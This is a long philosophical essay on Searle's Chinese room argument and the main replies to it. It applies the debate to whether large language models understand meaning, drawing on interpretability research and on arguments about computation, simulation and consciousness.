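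To test whether following a program is enough for understanding, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols from different batches by shape alone and for handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. In time the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories, while the Chinese remains meaningless to him. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

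Searle said that the same argument would apply to "any Turing-machine simulation of human mental phenomena". He let the programmers have any program they liked, so his argument assumes perfect replies and doesn't challenge the claim that a Turing machine could match human behaviour. He denied only that anything could understand solely because it was running the right program. He regarded brains as machines that think, and he allowed that people might one day build another machine with the same causal powers.

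*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that Turing had already described in 1948 a "paper machine", a person who carries out a program written in ordinary language. He wrote such a program for chess. Its operator need not know the rules of chess, or even that the symbols he writes down are moves. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 students in a stadium spend four hours doing small calculations and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

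### The argument without the room

The encyclopedia summarises Searle's reasoning about the room like this.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general argument that does not mention the room.

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic. They specify what to do with symbols by their shapes.
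2. Human minds have contents, or semantics. The belief that it is raining, for example, is about rain.
3. Syntax is not enough for semantics.
4. So programs are not enough for minds.

The room's job is to support the claim that syntax is not enough, and most of the replies below dispute that it does so.

Other critics, including Dennett and Chalmers, accept that a program is purely formal when it isn't running, but point out that a computer running it is a physical system in which millions of switches cause one another to change. Chalmers parodied the argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough for making a cake.

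The parody is a good objection to the wording, because what is true of a written program may not be true of a machine that runs it. But Searle thought that understanding also depends on the machine's materials, just as a cake requires flour and a hot oven as well as a recipe. The same program can run on electronic chips or water pipes, so it cannot guarantee that the machine has whatever physical properties understanding requires. The dispute is then over whether understanding requires particular physical properties, which the parody does not settle.

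### The systems reply

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the baskets of symbols. On this view, he acts as the computer's processor, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle's conclusion that syntax is insufficient for understanding would then not follow from the man's ignorance of Chinese.

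Searle found it hard to believe that a man who does not understand Chinese could, together with some bits of paper, form a system that does. In his main answer, the man memorises the rulebook, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. Everything in the system is then in the man, who still understands no Chinese, so nothing in the system does.

Copeland objects to that last step because a part of a person may be able to do something that the person cannot. When a fielder catches a cricket ball, for example, parts of his brain may solve equations that he could not solve or even read. So some part of the man who has memorised the rulebook might understand Chinese although he does not. The original version of the argument makes the opposite mistake. It infers that the whole system does not understand Chinese because the man inside it does not, but a brain can understand English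 even though no single neuron does.

Searle considered the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He answered that they are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" is followed by "squoggle-squoggle". In his view, the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He added that a stomach also processes information under some description, so by the same standard we would have to say that stomachs understand.

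The comparison with stomachs is weak, because nobody has found a way to interpret digestion as a sensible conversation. Searle's complaint about begging the question is fairer, because the systems reply explains how there could be understanding in the room but gives no reason to think that there is. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) likewise objects that the reply's supporters cannot say where in the system the understanding is or how to measure it. One way forward is to ask what the rulebook would have to contain. The paper points out that a Chinese speaker could ask the room to multiply any two numbers, so the book must include a method for multiplying. Levesque made a similar point with his room for adding numbers.

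It is unclear how far we can trust our sense of what it would be like to have memorised the rules. If they were those of a language model with 70 billion weights, the man would need more than 2,000 years to learn them at one weight a second, without sleep. Producing each word of a reply would then take about 140 billion steps of arithmetic, or more than 4,000 years at one step a second.

To show the danger of trusting our intuitions about the Chinese room, the Churchlands described a man waving a magnet in a dark room. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark. This doesn't refute Maxwell, because the man is waving the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks Searle has similarly slowed down the computations until we no longer recognise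 them as understanding. Dennett goes further and says that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that thinks too slowly cannot cope with its surroundings. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees, and it does seem that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than us, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. The room's slowness is therefore a reason to distrust our intuitions about it, but it gives us no reason to think that a faster room would understand.

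### The virtual-mind reply

Several of Searle's earliest critics, including the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, suggested that running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the system as a whole. Similarly, a games console can run two characters at once, one clever and one stupid, and neither is the console. On this reply, too, the room does not support Searle's claim that syntax is not enough for understanding.

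The philosopher David Cole argues that if anyone means what the Chinese replies say, it is someone other than Searle. Schank's programs answered questions about other people's meals, but a program that could pass for a person would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", and its answers would not give Searle's height or breakfast. Cole adds that one program might converse in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language, and deny in Chinese that it knew any Korean. The two speakers would then be distinct, so they could not both be Searle or both be the system.

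Penrose finds it very implausible that carrying out a procedure could produce a disembodied understanding that never affects the consciousness of the person doing it. The idea is certainly strange, but a more specific problem is that Cole shows only that any understanding in the room would not be Searle's, not that there is any. A character in a novel can also differ from the author in height and in what they ate for breakfast, even though the character understands nothing.

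The man's ignorance rules out the claim that whoever or whatever runs the program thereby comes to understand Chinese. The encyclopedia words strong AI this way in the first argument above, so Searle's argument works against that version. It does not rule out that running the program would produce understanding in something other than the man. To exclude this, Searle would need a separate reason to believe that syntax can never be enough for meaning, and examining what the man understands cannot provide one. To show that such understanding exists, his opponents would need some evidence besides the answers.

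### The robot reply

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one. Supporters of the robot reply agree that a computer shut in a room could not know what a hamburger is, but they propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras, arms and legs, so that it could learn as a child does, by looking at things and handling them. They accept all three of Searle's premises and his conclusion that a program alone is not enough for understanding. They deny that much follows for artificial intelligence, because a robot has a connection to the world as well as a program.

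Searle pointed out that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He also argued that adding cameras doesn't produce understanding. If he were inside the robot, some of the symbols he received could come from its camera, and some of those he sent out could move its legs, without his knowing it. He would still be matching symbols by the rulebook, with no idea what any of them refer to.

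Jerry Fodor, one of the philosophers who developed the computational theory of mind, replied that a man sitting in the robot's head might be the wrong kind of causal connection, and that this would not rule out every other kind. He admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. By that time, many philosophers thought that words and thoughts get their meaning at least partly from causal links with the things they are about. Putnam argued, for example, that a brain that had always been in a vat could not mean brains or vats by its words "brain" and "vat". On such a theory, a state inside a robot could represent kiwis if kiwis caused it in the right way, even if the man turning the pages had never heard of them. Searle rejected such theories and continued to connect meaning with consciousness.

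Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Searle's answer to the robot reply with an argument from Alexander Lerchner about how robots work. Sensors turn light, heat and pressure into voltages, and a converter turns the voltages into numbers. The program calculates with the numbers, and motors turn its results into movement. On this argument, the program deals only with numbers and is as cut off from the world as the man in the room. Lerchner uses the term "transduction fallacy" for the belief that calculating with such numbers could give rise to a subject with experiences.

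One difficulty is that people seem to work in much the same way. The retina turns light into nerve impulses, and no light reaches the neurons deeper in the brain. If converting signals were enough to cut a system off from the world, it would cut us off too. Bishop and Nasuto could answer that nerve impulses are real physical processes, while a computation is only a description that observers apply to the processes in a machine. But then the argument no longer concerns sensors and depends entirely on Searle's later claim that computation is not an intrinsic feature of physical systems.

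### The brain-simulator reply

Other critics proposed a program that, instead of storing facts about restaurants, would reproduce the firing of every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story and answering the questions. They argued that if we denied that this machine understood, we would have to deny that the Chinese speaker did. This directly challenges the claim that syntax is not enough for understanding, since a formal pattern that matches the activity of a brain that understands should be enough.

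Searle found it odd that supporters of strong AI would propose simulating a Chinese speaker's brain, because they had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He imagined the man in the room operating a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. The rulebook tells the man which valves to open and close, and the pipes then deliver an answer in Chinese. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought it obvious that the pipes don't either. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of neuron firing but leaves out the brain's power to cause understanding.

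In the original room, Searle could say from his own experience that he understood no Chinese, but nobody can report what it is like to be the pipes, so we have to judge them from outside. Gottfried Leibniz made a similar judgement early in the eighteenth century, when he imagined enlarging a thinking machine until one could walk around in it as in a mill. He wrote that one would find only parts pushing on one another, and nothing to explain a perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would find only cells releasing chemicals onto one another, and we know that brains understand things. So our failure to see any understanding in the pipes is poor evidence that there is none.

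Block had proposed an even larger machine in 1978, in which the whole population of China acts as the neurons of one brain. Each person has a list of telephone numbers and rings everyone on it whenever his own phone rings. Nobody needs to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters. The lists make that pattern match the firing of neurons in the brain of someone in a particular mental state, for example pain. Block was arguing against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system and not by what the system is made of. Functionalism seems to imply that the nation would be in pain even if none of its citizens were, which he found doubtful.

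Cole reversed Block's example by imagining that each of a person's neurons is conscious and knows that it spends its time taking in chemicals and releasing them onto its neighbours. These neurons would find it incredible that together they produce someone who understands English, and they would be wrong. We may be just as wrong to find it incredible that Block's nation could feel or understand anything. Cole's example does not show that it would, but it suggests that the parts of a mind are bad judges of what the whole can feel or understand.

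Searle thought that understanding depends on the causal powers of brains, and he left it to science to find out which other materials might have them. Pinker objects that those powers seem to lie in how neurons are connected to process information. If he is right, the pipes have these powers too, but if the powers lie in the brain's chemistry, the pipes lack them. The thought experiment with the man and the pipes can't settle which is true.

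### The other-minds reply

We cannot look into other people's minds, so we judge whether they understand a language by how they behave. A computer could in principle behave the same way. Searle's argument assumes that human minds have contents. One reply is that his evidence for this, except in his own case, is behavior, so he cannot reject the same evidence when it comes from a machine.

Searle answered that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He argued that the room shows a system can have the right program and the right outputs without understanding, so what we attribute must be something more than these.

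He is right that these are different questions, but the encyclopedia suggests that his answer may be too short. Natural selection could not have favoured a creature that understands over one that behaves in exactly the same way without understanding, because no predator, mate or rival could have told them apart. It would also seem rash to wait for a post-mortem on a visiting alien before deciding whether it had understood us.

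Searle came closer to dealing with this in discussing the combination reply, which puts a computer simulating a whole human brain inside a robot that behaves like a person. He agreed that we would find it irresistible to regard the robot as having a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he predicted that once we learned a formal program accounted for its behaviour, we would see it as an ingenious dummy. Neuroscientists may one day account for all our behaviour by the firing of neurons, and we would not conclude that we were dummies. Learning about the program would change our minds only if we already believed that programs cannot produce understanding, so Searle's prediction does not independently support his view.

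The one reply Searle did not object to was the many-mansions reply, that engineers will eventually build devices with whatever causal powers understanding needs, even if those devices are not computers. But he said that this gave up the thesis he had been attacking, that mental processes are computations on formal symbols.

It is not entirely clear what Searle meant by understanding. In the 1980 paper he focused on intentionality, the philosophers' term for a mental state's being about something, and said almost nothing about consciousness. By 2010 he was saying that the paper had concluded that a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". It may be possible to have one without the other. We say that a dog understands "walk" without first deciding what, if anything, it is like to be the dog. If understanding does require consciousness, then studying how well a program uses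 words cannot establish that it understands, and anyone who wants to know will need a theory of consciousness.

### Whether language models know what words mean

Schank's programmers wrote their scripts by hand, whereas a language model's rules come from adjusting billions of weights to predict the next piece of text. To follow these rules, the man in Searle's room would multiply and add instead of matching shapes, but he could still do it without knowing any Chinese. By 2015, Schank himself had come to believe that no computer can "understand when you tell it something".

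When asked in 2024, ChatGPT first answered that it understood English words and later that it lacked genuine comprehension. Neither answer is much evidence, because the model was trained on text written by people, including a great deal about Searle, and could have produced either one whether or not it understood anything.

Much of the recent debate is about whether anyone could learn what words mean from text alone. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared the task to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese. He called this the symbol-grounding problem. Thirty years later, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who write to each other through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the messages well enough to take the place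 of one writer. But it has never seen a coconut or a rope, and Bender and Koller thought it would give itself away when the other writer needed help with something new, such as fighting off a bear. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write.

The octopus thought experiment's prediction about performance now looks wrong, because language models give sensible advice on many kinds of unfamiliar emergencies. Its claim about meaning does not depend on that prediction. That claim differs from Searle's, though people often mention the two together. Harnad's symbol grounding problem might be solved by connecting the symbols to the world, whereas Searle thought that connecting them would not produce understanding.

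Some researchers deny that grounding is necessary. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that most words get their meaning from their relations to other words. Someone can use "justice" correctly by mastering its connections with "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of others. This argument is persuasive for "justice" but less so for "red". The linguist Witold Mańczak, whose work the paper builds on, accepted that the meanings of some words must be taken as self-evident, because definitions would otherwise be circular.

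The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they differ in sense, which is why learning that they are the same was a discovery. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, uses Frege's and Bertrand Russell's theories to ask which kinds of meaning a language model could have. A model might learn a good deal about the sense of an expression like "the morning star" from how people use it in text, even if the text did not connect it with anything in the sky.

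Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that an unavoidable ambiguity prevents language models from tying words to definite concepts. "Left" and "right" show how this might happen. A model can learn from text that most people write with their right hand and that the heart is slightly to the left. But a mirror image of our world would contain the same text, so the text cannot show which side is which. Few words can be swapped like this, and the more relations a model learns, the fewer alternative meanings will fit them all. Some ambiguity may remain, but the example does not show that it affects most words.

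Language models may also get their connection to the world from us. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen consider Lucy, who has never met the mathematician Peano and whose only belief about him is false. She can still refer to him because she picked up his name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a language model could refer to things in the same way, because it picked up its words from us.

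*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) answers that Lucy refers to Peano because she intends to, and that a language model lacks the required intentions. The point about Lucy seems right. But whether a program can have intentions is very close to what Searle and his critics were arguing about, so this answer will convince few people who don't already agree with Searle. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a different concern, that reference becomes too thin if it is only a chain from a model's output through its training data to a person and then to an object. The paper also asks whether reference must take the form it takes in people.

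Many models now process pictures as well as text. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, an essay from the early years of these systems, pointed out that you can show a model an apple through your phone's camera, ask what it is and what puddings you could make with it, and get good answers. The essay concluded that Searle's argument had failed, since the program now had both a map of word meanings and a link from words to things. That conclusion was too quick, because Searle had already considered adding a camera and thought it made no difference. The example is a better answer to Harnad. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) maintains that even with pictures, a model's output mostly reflects statistical associations among its own symbols, which one can test by examining the model's internal workings.

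### What researchers have found inside the models

The map of word meanings in Nonzero's essay places each word using a set of numbers. Suppose you score animals from 0 to 10 for deadliness and speed, so that a rattlesnake is (8, 3), a scorpion (5, 2) and a tiger (10, 10). The rattlesnake is then about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. A language model learns thousands of such numbers for each word during training, and words with similar meanings end up close together.

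*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews evidence against the sceptical view that models contain only a map of words. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that was strongest when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to photographs as well as to descriptions in several languages, which counts against the view that models keep pictures and words apart. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge instead of replying that it had none. The pattern therefore helped to produce talk of the bridge rather than just accompanying it.

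Another experiment used the board game Othello, in which placing a disc can turn over several of the opponent's. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to suggest legal moves, even in games that began with an opening excluded from its training. Li compares the model to a crow that listens at the window while two friends call out their moves, and then starts calling out legal moves of its own. Mimicry would seem a poor explanation if you then found seeds on the crow's perch laid out like the discs on the board, and moving a seed changed what it called next.

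The researchers found that the model's internal activity represented the board. They trained a second program to work out the state of each square from this activity, and its error rate was as low as 1.7%. When they altered the activity to change the colour of a disc, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

The clearest case is arithmetic. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a very small network to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which is 13 hours past the start of a new round, so the answer is 13. At first the network memorised its examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the new ones right. The researchers worked out how. The network turned the numbers *a* and *b* into angles, added the angles, and gave every possible answer *c* a score based on

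cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

The right answer always scores 1. With *k* = 1, an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's score. With a larger *k*, such as 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61, but one that is wrong by 17 scores 0.99. The network added up the scores for five values of *k*, and only the right answer scored high on all of them.

This is very different from Block's machine, which only plays back stored conversations. Beckmann and Queloz define understanding as grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels. A model can connect different descriptions of one thing, as with the bridge; connect things into facts about the world, as with the Othello board; or find a principle behind many facts, as with the clock. By that definition, language models understand some things.

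Searle's man could do all these calculations without ever thinking of a bridge, so in that respect the experiments do not weaken his argument. But he also claimed that the only reason to credit a Chinese subsystem with understanding was its correct answers, since it knew only which squiggle follows which. That is no longer true of current programs, because researchers can point to states between the question and the answer that keep track of particular things and affect what the program does. This gives supporters of the systems reply some of the independent evidence they lacked in 1980.

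*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that language models develop internal structures that track features of the world, such as places and dates, but denies that this settles whether they understand. A match between a model's internal states and something outside the model does not prove that the states represent it, because two models can have similarly arranged states without responding to the same thing. The bridge and Othello experiments partly answer this objection, since researchers changed the internal states and the models' behaviour changed accordingly. However, an Othello board has only 64 squares and a complete set of rules, so it is much easier to track than the world.

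Beckmann and Queloz also found that these mechanisms work alongside much cruder ones. Late in a game, the Othello model seems to rely less on its representation of the board and more on shortcuts. In tests of logic, researchers have identified a mechanism that handles the form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to its content can outweigh it. Models are less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than an argument about apples and fruit, although both are valid in traditional logic. People also find it harder to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, but Beckmann and Queloz think we are better at overriding such reactions and looking for a simple rule that covers every case.

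## Whether a simulated mind would be a mind

The Othello board represented inside a language model is evidence of understanding only if running a program can produce understanding, rather than just simulate it. In 1980, Searle argued that it can't. He pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched, and a simulation of a fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood. He saw no reason to think that a simulation of understanding would understand anything, and thought people made an exception for the mind because they still half believed it was separate from the body.

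### Storms and sums

Simulating something does sometimes produce it. A comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* gives the examples of a calculator and an Atari games console. A program that simulates the calculator gives correct sums, and one that simulates the console lets you play its games. A program that simulates a chess player also makes moves that count in a real game. So Searle's comparison shows only that simulating something does not always produce it, and leaves open whether thinking is more like raining or more like adding in this respect.

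We can move a system, stretch it or replace its parts while keeping the pattern in which the parts affect one another. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives every such change. Flying is not an organisational invariant, because an aeroplane on the ground can have the same pattern of interactions among its parts as one in the air. Nor is digestion, because pieces of metal could interact in the same pattern as the parts of a stomach without breaking down food. A suitable simulation has the same pattern of interactions as the original, so it has the original's organisational invariants but only represents its other properties.

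A simulated storm is not a storm, because a storm takes wind and water. Chalmers argues that most mental properties are different because they depend on how a system's states affect one another. Whether someone has learned or believes something, for example, depends on what caused that state and what it causes in turn. Some mental properties also depend on the surroundings, since nobody can know that it is raining unless it is. Conscious experience is harder to explain this way because what makes it an experience is how it feels, so Chalmers gives a separate argument for including it.

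A critic can answer that thinking seems to belong with adding only because no one except the thinker can observe it. We would notice if a simulated furnace left the house cold, but we might not notice if a simulated thinker had no thoughts. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the thoughts would be missing.

Chalmers's test also limits which programs his argument covers. A lookup table of a person's replies does not have the brain's pattern of interactions. As far as anyone knows, a language model does not have it either, since it produces similar replies by other means. The argument is about detailed simulations of brains, so it is of little help in deciding whether today's language models have minds.

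### Whether anything computes without an observer

Searle would not accept the calculator as a counterexample, because he thought its electrical states stand for numbers only to the people who use it. In 1990 he developed this idea into a new argument. He had intended the Chinese room to show that syntax is not enough for semantics, and he now argued that syntax is not part of physics either.

1. To compute is to manipulate symbols, such as 0s and 1s.
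2. No physical state is a symbol in itself. Somebody has to use it or interpret it as one.
3. So nobody can discover that a physical system computes. People can only assign a computation to it.
4. So nobody could discover that the brain is a digital computer.

Searle supports the second step with examples from people who believe that the brain computes. Engineers can use 4 volts and 7 volts to represent the two binary digits, but they could also build the same circuit from cats, mice and cheese, or train pigeons to peck as a Turing machine. By contrast, a carburettor can be brass or steel, but it has to produce certain physical effects, so nobody thinks it could be made of pigeons. Searle concludes that physics is irrelevant to what counts as a computer, as long as something in the object can be labelled 0 and 1.

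Searle concluded that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same form as the steps of the program. If the wall were big enough, it would also be running any program that the brain runs. Preston distinguishes two arguments here. One is that everything computes everything, which would make it trivial to say that the brain computes. The other, which Searle thought more fundamental, is that computation always depends on an observer.

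### Putnam's theorem about ordinary objects

Putnam had published a detailed argument for the triviality claim in 1988, as a theorem that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton (a machine without a tape, like Turing's wheel). Chalmers (1996) goes through the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. The example pairs a machine that has no input and alternates between two states, A and B, with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in the same total state twice. We can therefore divide its history into seven different stages and label each one.

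| Minute beginning at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Label | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

We define one physical state of the rock as "being in s1, s3, s5 or s7" and another as "being in s2, s4 or s6". The rock then alternates between these two states, as the machine alternates between A and B. The same method works for any other machine without input. We list the states the machine would go through and assign them in order to the stages of the rock. If implementing the right automaton were enough for having a mind, the rock would have one. Putnam took this to show that the computational theory of mind is mistaken.

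Chalmers replies that the labels describe only one run, whereas a machine's table also covers what the machine would do in other circumstances. Suppose we add a lever that holds the machine still, as on Turing's wheel, and let tapping the rock count as holding the lever. Nobody touched the rock during the seven minutes, so the labels still fit. But if someone had tapped it during the minute that began at 12:02, the machine should have stayed in A for the next minute. The rock would have gone on to s4, which is labeled B, or the tap would have put it into a new state with no label. Either way, the rock does not follow the machine's table.

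Chalmers then tries to repair the theorem and partly succeeds. An object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it implements every automaton without input. He accepts this, because such an automaton can only run through a fixed sequence of states, like a wind-up toy, and nobody should describe a mind that way. A more awkward case is a device that always prints 0 and also has a dial and a recorder that stores every input. By the definition so far, this device implements a machine that works out whether each input number is prime and then prints 0 regardless of the answer.

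Chalmers attributes this result to treating each state of a machine as a single undivided thing. His own definition divides the state into parts, like the squares of a tape. The physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the regions must reliably affect one another as the program specifies, including in combinations that never come up. If there are 1,000 parts with ten possible states each, the system has to respond correctly to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. He puts the chance that an arbitrary object would do so at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. One can still design a false implementation on paper, but even with three parts it would have to triple in size at every step, growing to 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps.

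This seems to me a good answer to the claim about the wall. Searle had already written that a tighter definition of computation, one requiring causal relations between a program's states, could probably avoid the conclusion that everything computes everything.

### What is left of the observer

Searle thought that his more fundamental argument would survive any such definition. He argued that we might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but they would not function as chairs until somebody sat on them or thought of them as seats. He granted that scientists might likewise find a pattern of events in his brain that matched the running of a program, but he denied that the pattern would be a computation without someone to interpret it.

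Once Searle grants the pattern of causes, much of his disagreement with Chalmers is about the word "computation". Chalmers claims that the right pattern of causes is enough for a mind, which would be just as interesting if we called the pattern something else. Searle was also less dogmatic than he is sometimes taken to be. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question whether brains are intrinsically digital computers, but he did not say that nobody could. Chalmers's definition makes a closely related question fairly clear, namely whether a brain runs a particular program.

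Searle's more substantial argument is that finding a program that matches the brain would not explain how the brain works. A word processor simulates a typewriter very well, but nobody concludes that typewriters work by running word processors. This example shows only that a match in outputs explains little. A typewriter's keys and levers do not affect one another the way the parts of a word-processing program do, so on Chalmers's definition a typewriter does not run the program. If a brain and a program matched part by part, the program would describe what causes what in the brain, which is much of what we want from an explanation.

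Observers have some choice in how they describe the computation a physical system performs. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count only a high voltage as 1, the output is 1 when both inputs are 1. If we also count a medium voltage as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is. The circuit satisfies both descriptions, and nothing in it makes either the right one. Chalmers accepts that a system usually implements many automata, but says that which ones it implements is an objective matter.

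Shagrir argues that this creates a problem for the view that the right program is enough for a mind. If one system can implement several very complex automata at once, it might have several minds. Chalmers does not find this absurd. He expects that a powerful enough computer running two suitable AI programs would have two minds, and that the Chinese room would also have two, one belonging to the man and the other to the marks on his paper. But two programs usually occupy different parts of a computer's memory, whereas Shagrir's case could involve two minds in the same events, which is much harder to believe.

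Another objection targets Chalmers's appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances. Cutting a connection that a brain is not using at the moment changes what the brain would do in other circumstances, but it seems odd that this could change what the person is feeling now. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that any open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given run of a program, at least for a limited time. If only what actually happens matters to experience, the rock is again a candidate for having experiences. Chalmers mentions an argument of this type by Tim Maudlin and says that it needs a full treatment. The objection is less of a threat to a computational account of understanding. Understanding plainly does depend on what would have happened, since someone who could answer only the questions that people happened to ask would not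 understand Chinese.

### Replacing neurons with chips

Even if it is an objective matter whether a computer runs the same program as a brain, a computer that does may lack conscious experience because it is made of the wrong material. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues against this using a thought experiment about a robot whose silicon chips interact in the same pattern as a person's neurons ("qualia" means how experiences feel).

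1. Assume that the robot has no experiences, because of what it is made of.
2. One could turn me into a copy of the robot gradually, by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does exactly the same job. The pattern of interactions, and therefore my behaviour, would stay the same throughout.
3. My experience would then either disappear suddenly at some point or fade away.
4. It would not disappear suddenly, because then a single neuron, or even a few molecules, could switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known law of nature has a jump like that.
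5. It would not fade away either, because then a rational and attentive person would be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
6. So the assumption is false, and the robot has experiences.

To support the fifth step, Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching basketball. Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he sees only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. His reasoning works exactly as well as it did before the operation. Joe's experience has faded without any loss of ability, whereas the two fade together when we fall asleep.

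In Searle's version of the process, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice reply that he sees a red object. Chalmers answers that this horrified thought could not occur anywhere in the brain, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before and Searle would not want to attribute it to the chips.

In a second version, surgeons install a chip circuit beside a small part of the brain and add a switch between the two. If the material affected how things look, each flick of the switch might make a red apple look blue or red again. But the person would never notice, because the switch does not affect what he thinks, says or remembers. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case. He adds that the molecules in our brains are constantly being changed, so if materials mattered, our experiences might be changing all the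 time too.

He says that somebody could in principle try the experiment, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute seriously when the person reported a constant red. This part is wrong. Because the two circuits do the same job, the person would give the same report whether or not the experience changed, so we cannot use the report to decide which theory is true.

A similar difficulty affects the fifth step. We believe that rational people are usually right about their own experiences, but our evidence comes from people with brains made of neurons. Someone who thinks a robot could sincerely but falsely report a headache has no particular reason to trust what a half-robot person says about their experiences. Chalmers could fairly reply that such errors would make the link between experience and thought strangely weak, but the argument is then about plausibility, which is all he claims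 for it.

Other critics doubt the second step because a chip may be unable to do everything a neuron does. Chalmers replies that his principle would still be true, since it concerns only systems that have the same pattern of interactions. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle could be true without supporting the idea of a conscious computer, because the laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to have the pattern that consciousness requires.

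If the argument works, it also applies to stranger systems. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who gradually take over one another's jobs and keep written records, until one person does everything. The result is roughly the Chinese room, with a brain simulation as its program. He concludes that the system of marks on paper would have experiences, though the person writing the marks would not share those experiences. Many readers will think an argument with this consequence must contain a mistake.

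### Whether a mind has to be alive

In recent years the main opposition has come from biology. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He challenges computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. He thinks AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current path, but that consciousness would be more plausible in AI systems that were more like brains or living things.

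Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* gives one of Seth's reasons. Some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism. A programmer could add it, but a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, just as a simulated stomach digests nothing. If consciousness depends on real metabolism, simulating it would not produce it, as with storms and digestion, and Chalmers is wrong to count it as an organisational invariant.

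Alexander Lerchner, a Google DeepMind researcher who does not speak for the company, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on biology in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). Lerchner argues that computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description" of physical events, because nature varies continuously and only someone with experiences can divide it into a finite set of meaningful states. Lerchner concludes that computation presupposes experience and so cannot produce it. On this view, a machine could be conscious, but only because of its physical makeup, not its program.

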